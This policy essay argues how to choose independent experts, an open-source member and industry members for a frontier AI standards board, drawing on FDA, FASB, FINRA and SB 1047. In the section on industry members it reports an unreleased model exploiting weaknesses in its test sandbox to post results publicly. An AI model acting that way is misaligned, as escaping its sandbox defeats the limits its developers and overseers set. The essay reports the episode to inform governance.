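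FASB still faced political pressure even though its members had cut their outside ties. In the early 1990s it planned to make companies count employee stock options as an expense. Companies objected, and in 1994 the Senate passed a resolution against the plan by 88 votes to 9. The following year FASB settled for a rule that mainly required disclosure, and it did not make the expense compulsory until 2004. This pressure did not depend on any member having a hidden financial interest, and an AI standards body could face the same resistance if it blocked a popular model.

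For the proposed UN panel on AI, Morse and colleagues suggested a lighter rule than FASB's. They would bar people who currently work for a company or government, or receive significant consulting fees from one, but would admit former employees. Each working group of 15 to 20 experts could include up to three people with industry ties. The experts who write the main report could then draw on current industry knowledge without having company representatives among them. A standards body could likewise admit a few people with industry ties to its technical committees, which advise but do not vote on rules.

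### What financial ties do to experts' votes

The best evidence on whether money changes expert votes comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside specialists to vote on questions about new drugs, such as whether the benefits outweigh the risks. It usually follows their advice but doesn't have to. Many committee members have received money from drug companies, so researchers can compare their votes with the votes of members who haven't.

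*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 committees between 2001 and 2004. At 73 per cent of the meetings, at least one voting participant disclosed a conflict of interest. Of the committee members and voting consultants, 28 per cent disclosed a conflict, but only 1 per cent of members stepped aside. In the 76 meetings that voted on a particular product, some kinds of conflict were weakly related to the votes. Removing everyone with a conflict would usually have made the result less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed the majority at any meeting.

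*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial tie only to the company seeking approval had odds of voting in its favour 1.49 times those of members with no ties. The ratio was 4.97 for members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone. If a member without ties had a 50 per cent chance of supporting the company, these ratios would mean chances of about 60 and 83 per cent. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no statistically significant bias.

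The advisory-board result doesn't prove that the appointment changed anyone's mind, because a company may invite experts who already like its products. Either way, an expert whom a developer has picked as a friendly adviser shouldn't judge that developer's model for a standards body.

Pham-Kanter's finding about multiple ties suggests that a scientist with grants from five AI developers could judge a single appeal fairly, but it offers little reassurance about general rules. A drug committee often decides whether one company may sell one product, so money from a competitor can offset a member's bias toward that company. An AI board would also write rules for the whole industry, and every developer might want cheaper tests or a higher limit on acceptable risk. The scientist might treat all five developers equally and still be too lenient with all of them.

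Drug companies have to submit trial data under long-established rules, while the methods for testing frontier models are still changing, which leaves more room to interpret results in a company's favor. Thousands of doctors outside the drug companies can read a clinical trial. Fewer people can examine a frontier model, so excluding everyone with a past tie would rule out a larger share of the available experts. FDA committees also only advise, so agency staff can correct a biased vote. If the companies' planned body has no supervisor, nobody would have the authority to correct a biased vote by its board.

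Cutting an expert's financial ties may not change how they think. Allen and Ramanna (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, studied whether FASB members' careers predicted the kind of standards they proposed, using comment letters from the largest audit firms to rate the proposals. Members from financial services were more likely to propose standards that the auditors considered more relevant to investors' decisions but less reliable, meaning harder to verify, partly because they favoured fair value, which records an asset at its current market price instead of its purchase price.

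These members had cut their ties, so a current employer could not explain the pattern. Nor is it evidence of corruption, since fair value is a respectable position in accounting. With so few members, the effect of their careers is also hard to separate from other changes in finance at the time. Still, the study is a good reason to mix backgrounds when designing a board. If the technical experts all trained models at large companies, they might think first of tests that suit those companies' methods, even if none of them owned shares in the companies.

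### Matt Clifford and the limits of recusal

In 2026 British officials had to decide whether someone could work for a frontier developer and lead a public body at the same time. Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI, was the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science, including AI. Officials learned on 31 July that he intended to join Anthropic, and in August they agreed conditions under which he could remain chair. The science minister, McDonald (2026), later told Parliament that Clifford would step aside from decisions that could benefit Anthropic and could not use ARIA's information to help the company.

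On 2 September Anthropic announced Clifford's appointment as managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" and asked ministers whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 7 September Clifford said he would leave ARIA so that his new job would not become a distraction (Jones, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Stan thought the facts could support both accounts (*Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, 2026).

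Clifford agreed to stay as ARIA's chair until 6 November, under tighter conditions, while the government looked for a successor. ARIA had to report every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards and could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time. Clifford had to step aside from decisions that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic by affecting the wider AI sector.

Recusal would be much harder on the board of a frontier AI body than at ARIA, which also funds work in fields such as neurotechnology and climate science that have little to do with Anthropic. At an AI body with perhaps a dozen members, nearly every rule would affect each developer, so a board member who worked for one would have to recuse themselves from most of the agenda. Anyone who currently works for a developer should therefore be ineligible for an independent seat. Recusal makes more sense for someone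 who used to work for a developer, because the conflict mainly concerns that company's appeals.

No evidence has emerged that Clifford favoured Anthropic at ARIA. Officials had approved the arrangement in advance, but it failed because MPs did not trust it. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked what criteria the officials had applied and whether they had considered how the conflict would look to the public. A standards body can avoid that argument by publishing its criteria before it chooses a candidate.

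The openDemocracy opinion article *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke* argued that people who join AI companies can no longer expect the public to treat them as independent. This is reasonable while they hold the job, but it is much less clear whether it should apply for the rest of their careers.

### Whether past employment should disqualify

The US government seems to have applied a version of the lifelong rule to Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose him to lead CAISI, then replaced him with Chris Fall, a scientist from the first Trump administration. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed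 Burns after realising that he used to work for Anthropic. Kahn also gave Burns's past job as the reason.

The government was then in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over the company's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Transformer attributed the removal, four days into the job, partly to this hostility. In an August letter, Congressman Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the removal and noted that many people suspected the same motive (Khanna, 2026). If the reports are right, the objection was more to Anthropic than to company experience in general, since Christiano's past at OpenAI did not prevent him from serving as CAISI's head of AI safety.

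Fall resigned after about three months. By November CAISI had a new name, still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Nobody can say whether Burns would have prevented any of this, but his removal did not make the office more independent. The episode shows that experts need protection from governments as well as companies. A candidate who works for a government agency with an interest in the board's decisions should not count as independent either.

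There is a reasonable case for excluding former employees of AI companies, because they may have friends at their old company, share its assumptions or hope to return. Allen and Ramanna's findings suggest that the influence of a professional background can outlast the job. Former employees who left in anger may instead be biased against the company, which might reasonably object to having them decide its appeals.

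Former employees know where a safety report is likely to be thin and which internal records to request. A blanket ban on them would exclude many of the few people able to question a developer in detail, including those who resigned because they thought the developer was careless. It would also treat Coxon, who gave up his equity, the same as a colleague who left with valuable shares. The better rule is to admit former employees after a cooling-off period, require them to sell their shares, and keep them out of their old company's cases for longer than that period. A board should also avoid filling its expert seats with people from the same company.

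Any independence rule should apply equally to every company. Otherwise, whoever controls the appointments can use independence as an excuse to remove people they dislike.

### Eminent scientists or experienced overseers

Hassabis wants Turing Award winners on the board, and Thomas wants experienced overseers. Both would require members to understand AI, but they disagree about how much technical knowledge a member needs and what other skills a member should have.

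Fame doesn't show that an expert is independent. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, and his fellow winner Geoffrey Hinton worked at Google until 2023. Eminent people also tend to be busy. Stoltmann and Edwards complained that Heyman held about six governance and advisory roles at once. A scientist with a laboratory, lectures and several advisory posts might not have time to read a 300-page safety report.

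Overseers can be too easily satisfied when they don't know the subject well. Suppose a developer reports that its model attempted deception in only 1 per cent of tests. An experienced investigator would ask who ran the tests and whether anyone had left out bad results. A scientist might ask whether the model had recognised that it was being tested, because if it had, the figure could mean very little. A board needs someone with the technical knowledge to ask about this and someone who will keep pressing when the developer avoids a question.

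People who fit Thomas's profile can also have conflicts of interest. Those who resemble activist investors often come from finance, and many will own shares in technology companies. FINRA's experience suggests that people who know an industry well aren't always committed to protecting the public. Stoltmann and Edwards found that its public governors had often had long careers on Wall Street and that few were known mainly as advocates for investors.

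Nobody has compared scientists and overseers on an AI board, so a designer cannot settle the dispute with evidence. It would be sensible to recruit both and test the skill that each will need. The body could give every candidate an old safety report with a serious flaw that its staff already understand, then have the candidate question someone playing the developer. This would show whether a famous scientist can keep pressing an evasive witness and whether an experienced regulator can follow the technical answer. Thomas also wanted independent members to command respect across the industry, and doing well in this exercise would help with that more than a prize would.

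### A screen for independence

The screen below covers six ties. A "covered company" is a frontier developer, its parent, or one of its major investors or suppliers. Investors and suppliers are included because large technology companies may both sell computing power to a developer and own part of it. The one-year, three-year and 20 per cent limits follow FINRA and Nasdaq, but a standards body could reasonably choose stricter ones.

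| Tie | What to ask | Rule for an independent seat |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Has the candidate worked for, advised or been a director of a covered company? | No current role, paid or unpaid, and none in the past year. For three years after leaving, no part in that company's cases |
| Equity | Do the candidate, a partner or dependent children hold shares, options or other claims on a covered company's value? | Sell everything first. Broad index funds are acceptable |
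| Grants | Does a covered company pay for the candidate's research or team? | End the funding or transfer it to someone else first |
| Free compute or model access | What would it cost to buy, and can the company withdraw it? | Treat it as a grant, unless any researcher can get the same terms |
| Donors | Who funds the candidate's employer, and do they own part of a covered company? | Publish the main donors. No seat if donors with large stakes in covered companies provide 20 per cent or more of the employer's income |
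| Future jobs | Has a covered company offered or discussed work? | End the talks first and report any approach during the term |

Four invented candidates show how it would work.

The first candidate is a professor who has won the Turing Award. She owns no shares, but one developer gives her laboratory $3 million a year and free computing power worth another $1 million. Both the grant and the computing power disqualify her, and Pham-Kanter linked ties to a single company, like hers, to favourable votes. She could qualify if the university moved the grant to a colleague and the laboratory paid for its own computing. If her students' work depends on the money, she may prefer to keep it and advise a technical committee instead.

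The second candidate is a safety engineer who left a developer 14 months ago. He has no other job in the industry, but he still holds vested shares in the developer and cannot take a seat until he has sold them. The company is private, so he must wait for it to arrange a sale. A blind trust would not help, because he would know what was in it. After the sale he could join the board, but he would stay out of his former employer's cases for the rest of the three years.

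The third runs research at a non-profit that tests models. Three developers give her team free early access, and the non-profit gets 60 per cent of its income from a foundation whose founder owns a large stake in one of those developers. Publishing these facts would not be enough, because the foundation's share of income is three times the limit and the developers could end her team's work by withdrawing access. She would have to leave the non-profit to serve, which makes her a good candidate for one of the full-time positions.

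The last candidate is a retired bank examiner with a diversified pension and 25 years' experience questioning executives. A developer recently asked whether she would consider a policy job after a term on the board. Once she has declined in writing, she passes the screen more easily than any of the others, but she knows the least about AI. Whether she gets the seat should depend on how she does in the exercise with the flawed safety report.

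## Choosing who speaks for open-source developers

Open-source developers are the other group Hassabis named for his board. They are harder to represent than independent experts because anyone can become an open-source developer without joining an organization, and because some of the world's richest companies claim to speak for them. Whoever designs the board should first ask whether open-source developers need a seat.

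### Why rules for closed models fit open ones badly

Many safety rules assume that a developer keeps control of its model after release. With staged access, the developer starts with a few vetted users, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, and lets in more if nothing goes wrong. With post-release monitoring, it looks for signs of misuse, such as repeated requests for help with hacking, and closes the accounts responsible. It can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 under the export-control order, because users reach the model through a connection the developer can cut.

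A developer that publishes its model's weights can give testers a month with the model beforehand, but once the weights are online it cannot see who is using them. Hassabis wanted frontier developers to help the standards body fix critical vulnerabilities found after release. The publisher of an open-weight model can issue a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Hassabis also recommended watermarking AI-generated images, but people who run an image model on their own computers may be able to switch the watermark off.

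Careful drafting can avoid some of these problems. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assured open-source developers that this covered only models a developer still controlled, and that downloaded models "will not contain an immutable kill switch". Developers would also have had to take reasonable care that anyone could trace the actions of modified versions, as far as reasonably possible. This was harder to do with open weights, because a company can keep records of the modified versions on its own servers but may never learn that others exist.

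Compliance costs are another concern because they take a larger share of a small developer's budget. SB 1047 called for a yearly independent audit, a yearly compliance statement signed by a senior executive, and a report within 72 hours of any safety incident. Much of this work costs about the same whatever the developer's size. A $2 million audit would hardly matter to OpenAI, but it would take 5% of the budget of a laboratory that spends $40 million a year.

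This concern is weaker at the frontier. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and a group with that much to spend can also pay for an auditor. Under Hassabis's benchmark threshold, however, the rules could cover small groups if capable models become much cheaper to build.

### Arguments for a seat

People who work with open-weight models know how users change them after release. Users train the models further on their own data (fine-tuning), compress them to run on cheaper machines, and remove the safeguards that make them refuse dangerous requests. A test of the original model alone can miss what a modified version will do. Someone who has removed these safeguards can tell the testers how long it takes and what it costs. Most of this knowledge belongs on the technical committee, since the staff design the tests. The board also needs some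 of it when deciding how much risk to accept, because it should give very little weight to a safeguard that users can remove in an afternoon.

Supporters of open weights also value scrutiny by outsiders. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) says that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while open ones let many researchers look for flaws and develop safeguards. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but not with this part. In a post on Anthropic's website, he wrote that broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

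Amodei wanted tests to settle the question, and the answer may differ between cyberattacks and biology. But even if the signatories are right, they have shown only that open models are useful, not who should sit on a board. Experience with open models is still relevant to board membership because people used to inspecting a model themselves may be less willing to accept a closed developer's summary of its own results.

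The most persuasive argument for an open-source seat is that it would help protect open-source developers from rules that favour their closed competitors. For example, a rule that every developer must be able to withdraw its model sounds prudent to a board member who has never published weights, but it would in effect ban open frontier models, because developers can't recall weights that others have downloaded. Independent members could vote the rule down if someone explained this to them.

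Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, is a likely subject for such a dispute. Closed developers don't want competitors to copy their models this way. The signatories of the open letter called distillation a widely used and legitimate technique, and wanted targeted laws against unlawful copying instead of sweeping restrictions. Amodei also favoured targeted measures, but he wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. A board of independent scientists and closed developers would hear the closed developers' commercial case much better than the open-source developers' case.

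### Arguments against, and the replies

Open-source representatives may want lax rules. Even after an AI cyberattack on his own company, the chief executive of Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open models, argued that existing cyber laws were probably enough to govern AI (Bolt, 2026, *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need*). Meta, which signed the open letter, opposes any review before release and has warned that even a month's delay could make the United States lose its lead (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026, *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*).

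Closed developers also have commercial interests, and most proposals still give them seats. One open-source member among a dozen cannot weaken a rule without persuading others, and objections raised openly in a meeting are easier to answer than lobbying outside it. This argument would fail if open-source members could block a rule, or if they regularly voted with industry members who also wanted lighter testing.

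Critics can also point out that no representative has a solution to the problem of irreversible release. The signatories themselves admitted that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". The only chance to prevent harm from an open model is therefore before publication.

This is a good reason for stricter testing before release, but not for leaving open-source developers off the board. Amodei, who runs a company that keeps its own models closed, wanted the same compulsory tests for all sufficiently capable models, without assuming in advance that open ones were more dangerous. He also mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training methods that might make open weights safer. The board should set the same risk limit for open and closed models. To apply it fairly, testers would have to examine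 an open model with its safeguards removed, since someone will remove them. Some open models would then fail where a closed model with the same abilities passed. An open-source member could reasonably challenge how the staff measured the risk, but should not expect a higher limit.

The objection about accountability is harder to answer. Members of a trade union can vote out their representative, but open-source developers have no equivalent body that could hold such a vote. Someone who claims to speak for them may be speaking for an employer or a few friends, and nobody could prove otherwise.

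Independent experts also have no constituency and hold seats because of what they know. An open-source member can be chosen on the same basis. This member would have experience publishing and modifying models and a duty to consult other developers, but would not claim a mandate from them. The title "representative" would slightly overstate this role, so the board's designers might prefer "member with open-source experience".

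### California's Board of Frontier Models

SB 1047 is the main precedent for an open-source seat. It would have created a Board of Frontier Models within California's Government Operations Agency, and lawmakers changed the proposed board considerably over the summer of 2024. The table compares the July version, from LegiScan's *Bill Text*, with the final text, from the California Legislature's *SB 1047*. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the final text to 3 September.

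| | 3 July 2024 | 3 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Five | Nine |
| Chosen by the governor and confirmed by the Senate | One each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia | One each from the open-source community and the AI industry; one expert each in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in AI safety, and in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure |
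| Chosen by the Speaker of the Assembly | One, of any background | Two academics with expertise in AI |
| Chosen by the Senate Rules Committee | One, of any background | Two, of any background |
| Main power | Supervising a new Frontier Model Division, which would write rules and guidance | Approving the agency's regulations and guidance before they took effect |
| Separate open-source committee | Yes | No |
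| Financial interests | No ban | No financial interest in any entity the board regulated |

The open-source community kept its seat, but its share of the board fell from a fifth to a ninth. Industry's share fell by the same amount, and most of the new seats went to experts. The July version also had an advisory committee for open-source AI, which would have written testing guidelines for less dangerous open models and advised on tax credits and future policy. The final bill dropped the committee. The agency still had to consider the open-source community's views when it set thresholds and audit rules, but that is a weaker guarantee than a standing committee.

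The ban on financial interests would have kept the open-source seat from any engineer with shares in a large company that published a frontier model, however much of the company's work was open. The ban also applied to the industry seat, which would have pushed the governor towards someone from a company too small for the board to regulate. Members could not take instructions from anyone or serve for more than eight years in a row.

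The bill left the choice of open-source member to the governor. It didn't define the open-source community or require the governor to consult any developers before choosing. Senate confirmation would have given developers a chance to object. But members would have served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, so the governor could have dismissed an open-source member who became inconvenient.

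None of this took effect, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He then convened a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). On 29 September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which has no such board. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and issue transparency reports. It also requires a state emergency office to set up a system for reporting serious incidents.

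The Governor of California (2025) announced that the Department of Technology would recommend updates to SB 53 every year, taking into account "multistakeholder input", new technology and international standards. Open-source developers had been offered one vote in nine on every regulation, but ended up with only a chance to comment. This mattered less than it might have because SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure, so a board would have had fewer rules to approve. Losing a vote would matter much more on a standards body that could stop a release, as Hassabis eventually wants.

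### Hassabis and Thomas on open-weight models

Hassabis would give open-source representatives a place on the board, but Thomas would keep companies that deploy open-weight models out of the SRO altogether. These companies, which run the models for staff or customers, would follow rules written by the supervisor.

An American company that trained a frontier model and published the weights would meet Thomas's threshold for membership and could vote. But he leaves out companies that run and adapt models made by others, as much of the open-source world does. Foreign developers would also have to obey the SRO's rules without votes or board seats.

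Thomas proposed a public registry for open-weight models from abroad. The supervisor would test models at public expense and list those that passed, and companies in the United States could deploy only listed models. The companies would have to attest, under penalty, that they hadn't fine-tuned a model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous. If a model failed, someone could resubmit it with a proposed fix but would have to pay for the second test.

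Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a good test of both plans. It came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and the Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models. Chinese models were already popular with developers, accounting for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, as Stan (2026) reported in August in *Hugging Face CEO*.

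Under Hassabis's plan, a model like Kimi K3 would eventually have to pass the body's tests before anyone could deploy it in the US market, but he did not explain how the body would enforce this when anyone can download the model from abroad. An open-source representative would not help much, because they could not commit Kimi's developer, Moonshot, to anything. Congress would be very unlikely to give Moonshot the seat, since Thomas is surely right that it would never let a Chinese firm vote on American rules.

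Thomas's registry doesn't need Moonshot's cooperation, because it regulates American companies that a court can reach. He conceded that determined individuals would still get unlisted models, but he expected the rules to work better for businesses, which account for most of the use and, in his view, much of the risk.

In his post, Amodei made a serious objection to bans on Chinese models that also applies to that last point. People planning a cyberattack or a biological attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so stopping businesses from using a model would not stop them. The registry would therefore protect a bank's customers from an unreliable model without keeping a dangerous one from a terrorist. Amodei concluded that testing would have to be global and include China, which he thought possible for biological weapons because they threaten China too. An American board cannot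 bring about global testing, whoever sits on it.

The registry would also burden people who have no say in its rules. According to Stan, after American models broke into Hugging Face, investigators used a Chinese model to find out what had happened. A security team in that position might not be able to wait for the supervisor to test the latest version. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own medical records may weaken a safeguard without knowing it, so its lawyers may refuse to sign the attestation. People who adapt models for a living would probably spot such problems in a draft of the rules, but Thomas gives them no formal part in writing it.

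The registry is still the more workable way to handle foreign models, and it can be combined with an open-source seat, which better protects American developers. But if the supervisor writes the rules for deploying open-weight models, an open-source member of the SRO's board has no vote on them. So the supervisor should publish its drafts, reply in writing to comments, and consult a small committee of people who deploy and modify open models, similar to the one California dropped. The self-regulatory body that Stan described in September has no supervisor to do this.

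Besides Chinese developers, Thomas's exclusion would cover Cohere in Canada and Mistral AI in France, which both release open-weight models. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* describes laboratories outside the United States as friendlier to open source. Thomas argues that foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests, but this matters less for the board if its members stay out of testing. He also argues that foreign firms normally follow US rules without helping to write them. That is enough reason to deny Cohere a vote, but Cohere should be able to comment on drafts and submit models for testing. A Canadian researcher with no stake in any developer could reasonably hold the open-source seat.

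### Who could fill the seat

The signatures on the July letter show that many kinds of organisation say they support open models. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 initial signatories, which did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenAI and Google signed later. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, noted that Microsoft organised the letter and that it had 235 signatories by early August. They included the chipmaker Nvidia, Amazon, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Linux Foundation and smaller groups such as EleutherAI, a non-profit that researches open models.

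A large company that releases weights would know the technical problems and could easily spare someone to attend meetings. But its interest in openness may depend on what else it sells. Shepard (2026) pointed out that open-weight models could spread the use of AI and so increase sales of Nvidia's chips. Google signed the letter while keeping its leading Gemini models closed, and it would expect an industry seat anyway. If a Google employee also held the open-source seat, the company would have two seats, leaving none for small developers.

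Hugging Face would once have seemed a natural choice for the open-source seat. More than 18 million people use it to share over 3 million models, so its staff see a far wider range of open-source work than any single developer. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy it for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. Even if Nvidia keeps that promise, Hugging Face's staff will work for a major supplier to frontier developers, so they would fail the independence screen.

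Companies often fund and run the foundations that look after open-source projects, even though these foundations seem more neutral. The Agentic AI Foundation, which develops shared standards for AI agents, describes itself as a place where competitors can agree without any one of them taking control. In February 2026 it made David Nalley, an executive at Amazon's cloud business, chair of its governing board. Salivio (2026), in *Agentic AI foundation names David Nalley as Board Chair*, reported that the foundation had also added 97 members, for a total of 146. The new Gold members included American Express, JPMorgan Chase, Lenovo and Huawei. The new Silver members were more mixed, and included Mistral AI and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI.

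Nalley has more than twenty years of experience in open source, and nothing suggests that he favours Amazon in his role as chair. The membership suits the foundation's purpose, since a bank that wants its agents to work with other companies' software should help write the standard. It is less suitable for a safety board because, if the foundation nominated someone for the open-source seat, the nominee might well work for a large company with its own position on frontier rules.

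Elections have had similar results at OASIS, a consortium for open standards and open-source projects. In July 2025 it filled five of its eleven board seats. According to OASIS Open's *Anthropic, EY, and Johns Hopkins APL Executives Elected to OASIS Board* (2025), the winners included the head of information security at Anthropic, a partner at the accounting firm EY, a Microsoft employee and a scientist from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. A year later Anthropic was the best-known AI company missing from the open-weights letter. A company can support open standards while keeping its models closed, because an open standard is a public document that any company can follow. A seat on an "open" organisation's board is therefore little evidence of whether someone understands open-weight models.

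A non-profit laboratory would have fewer commercial conflicts. The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, called Ai2 the open-source leader in its November 2025 list of US model builders. Ai2's Olmo models are fully open, but most are fairly small, so its researchers would know a lot about openness but less about building frontier models. The board would still have to check who funds such a laboratory. Open-source groups often train on donated computing power, which the independence screen would usually count as a grant.

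The last option is to give the seat to an individual who doesn't represent an organization, perhaps someone who maintains a widely used model or studies modified ones. This person would have the fewest loyalties but also the least support. Finding a good candidate would depend on how the board searched.

### Election, nomination or open application

An election would give the open-source member the clearest claim to speak for other developers, but it would be hard to agree on who should vote. Opening the vote to anyone with a Hugging Face account would invite fraud, because accounts are easy to create, and a large company could win a low-turnout poll by asking its staff to vote. Limiting the vote to maintainers of popular models would be safer, but developers can inflate download counts. The voters would also include many Chinese developers, whose models are widely downloaded, and limiting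 the election to Americans would exclude much of the community the member is meant to represent.

Letting foundations nominate candidates is quicker. Foundations know who does good work, and they can check a candidate's record before nominating them. But the Agentic AI Foundation's membership suggests that they would know their member companies' employees best. Asking several foundations for names would help only a little if the same companies fund all of them.

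Under open application, anyone can apply or suggest a name. This is the best way to find a capable person whom no foundation has noticed, but it gives a lot of power to whoever chooses. Closed developers should not choose, because they could pick the most agreeable applicant. The independent members are better placed to do it. They should first publish a shortlist and give developers a few weeks to comment. Foundations could still suggest candidates on the same terms as everyone else.

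The open-source representative should have to pass the same independence screen as the experts. A Meta or Nvidia engineer can argue for open weights from an industry seat, where everyone will understand whom they work for. The representative should also have to report any change in their employer's ownership, and should leave the board's open-source seat if a frontier developer or one of its major suppliers buys the employer.

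Candidates should have recent experience of releasing, maintaining or modifying models that other people use. The selectors could ask each candidate to describe a model whose weights they would not publish. Anyone who cannot think of one is unlikely to judge a dangerous model fairly. Candidates who would never publish a capable model belong in a different seat. The selectors could also give candidates a rule requiring developers to withdraw any model that proves dangerous, and ask them to rewrite it for open weights without accepting more risk. A good answer might replace withdrawal with longer testing before release, including tests of modified versions. Exempting open models would be a bad answer because it would accept more risk.

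Once appointed, the member should publish a short record of whom they consulted before major votes, including small developers and people outside the United States. Consulting these people takes time, and many maintainers have no employer willing to pay for it. The body should pay for the member's time and some research help, or the seat will usually go to someone whose company can afford to pay for that time.

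## Giving seats to industry without giving it control

People who work for a frontier developer fail the independence screen, so they can join the board only in seats openly reserved for industry. An SRO doesn't need such seats. NERC's trustees, for example, are independent of the power companies, which influence its standards through ballots and committees instead. But FINRA, the usual model for frontier AI, gives brokerage firms ten seats.

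### What industry members contribute

Developers learn things about their models before anyone else does. In July 2026 OpenAI described an unreleased model it had been testing on long tasks in a sandbox, a closed environment with no access to the wider internet. Kahn reported that the model had conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment, and spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sandbox to post the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this kind of behaviour, so the company paused the model's deployment and built new safeguards. No outside expert could have warned a board about the behaviour until OpenAI published its account.

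Companies may also react sooner than officials. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) argues for private AI standards and cites the EU's AI Act as a warning. European regulators spent more than a year on a draft that assumed each AI system would serve a single purpose, then had to overhaul it after ChatGPT appeared. The people building such systems would have been less surprised, although the sandbox episode shows that their own models can surprise them too.

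Industry members can tell the board when a rule will not work. Mueller and Yoo recall a contest over internet standards in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), backed by many governments, planned a complete set of networking standards in advance. These were too complicated to be practical and lost to protocols from the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose engineers wanted to see working versions before approving a standard. On an AI board, an industry member could point out that a proposed test needs six weeks of computing time when the review period lasts 30 days.

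Mueller and Yoo also expect companies to follow rules more willingly if they helped write them. This is plausible, but they don't measure it.

Most of these benefits don't require a vote. Engineers on loan can help draft the rules, and a committee of safety officers can report new dangers. A seat also lets companies correct a misunderstanding just before the board decides, and it gives them a reason to join a body they could otherwise ignore. That incentive matters less once the law makes membership compulsory. The case for industry seats is therefore strongest for a voluntary body, which is also the kind that companies can most easily control.

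### Weak rules and rules against rivals

Industry members could misuse their seats in two ways, which call for different remedies. The first is to weaken the rules for everyone, for example by raising the level of risk a model may pose and still pass. Every developer would save money, so none would complain, and independent members would have to notice the problem themselves.

Established companies could also shape the rules against their rivals. Suppose the board required every developer to run its tests in a type of secure facility that only three companies own. Those companies could honestly call this a safety measure, while a newcomer would have to spend a year building a facility. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that a large firm may use a standard to raise smaller competitors' costs, and that less expert participants may not foresee the effects of a technical choice. The injured company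 would have a reason to object, but it may have no seat on the board or may not exist yet.

Mueller and Yoo think the differing interests of chipmakers, cloud providers, model developers and makers of AI applications offer some protection. But nearly all the industry members of a frontier AI board would be model developers. Their rivalry might stop one of them from writing a rule that suited it alone, but it wouldn't stop them from agreeing on tests that cost them little. The same rule can do both kinds of harm if the pass mark is low and the paperwork is expensive.

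### How FINRA fills its industry seats

Under FINRA's *By-Laws of the Corporation*, public governors must outnumber industry governors, and firms of different sizes vote in separate elections. Size depends on a firm's number of registered persons, meaning staff licensed to deal in securities. The numbers of firms below come from FINRA's notice of its 2026 election (FINRA, 2026).

| Seats | Number | Who fills them |
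|---|---|---|
| Small firms (1 to 150 registered persons) | 3 | 2,847 small firms, by election |
| Mid-size firms (151 to 499) | 1 | Mid-size firms, by election |
| Large firms (500 or more) | 3 | 156 large firms, by election |
| Stock exchange floor members; independent dealers and insurance affiliates; investment company affiliates | 3, one for each group | The board, from the nominating committee's candidates |
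| Public | 11 to 14 | The board, from the nominating committee's candidates |
| Chief executive | 1 | The board |

Small firms outnumber large ones by about 18 to 1. If all firms voted together with one vote each, the small ones could win all seven elected seats. If votes depended on the number of staff, the large firms might win them all. Separate elections guarantee seats to both groups, but a small firm's vote then counts for much less than a large firm's. Each small-firm seat represents 949 firms, while each large-firm seat represents 52.

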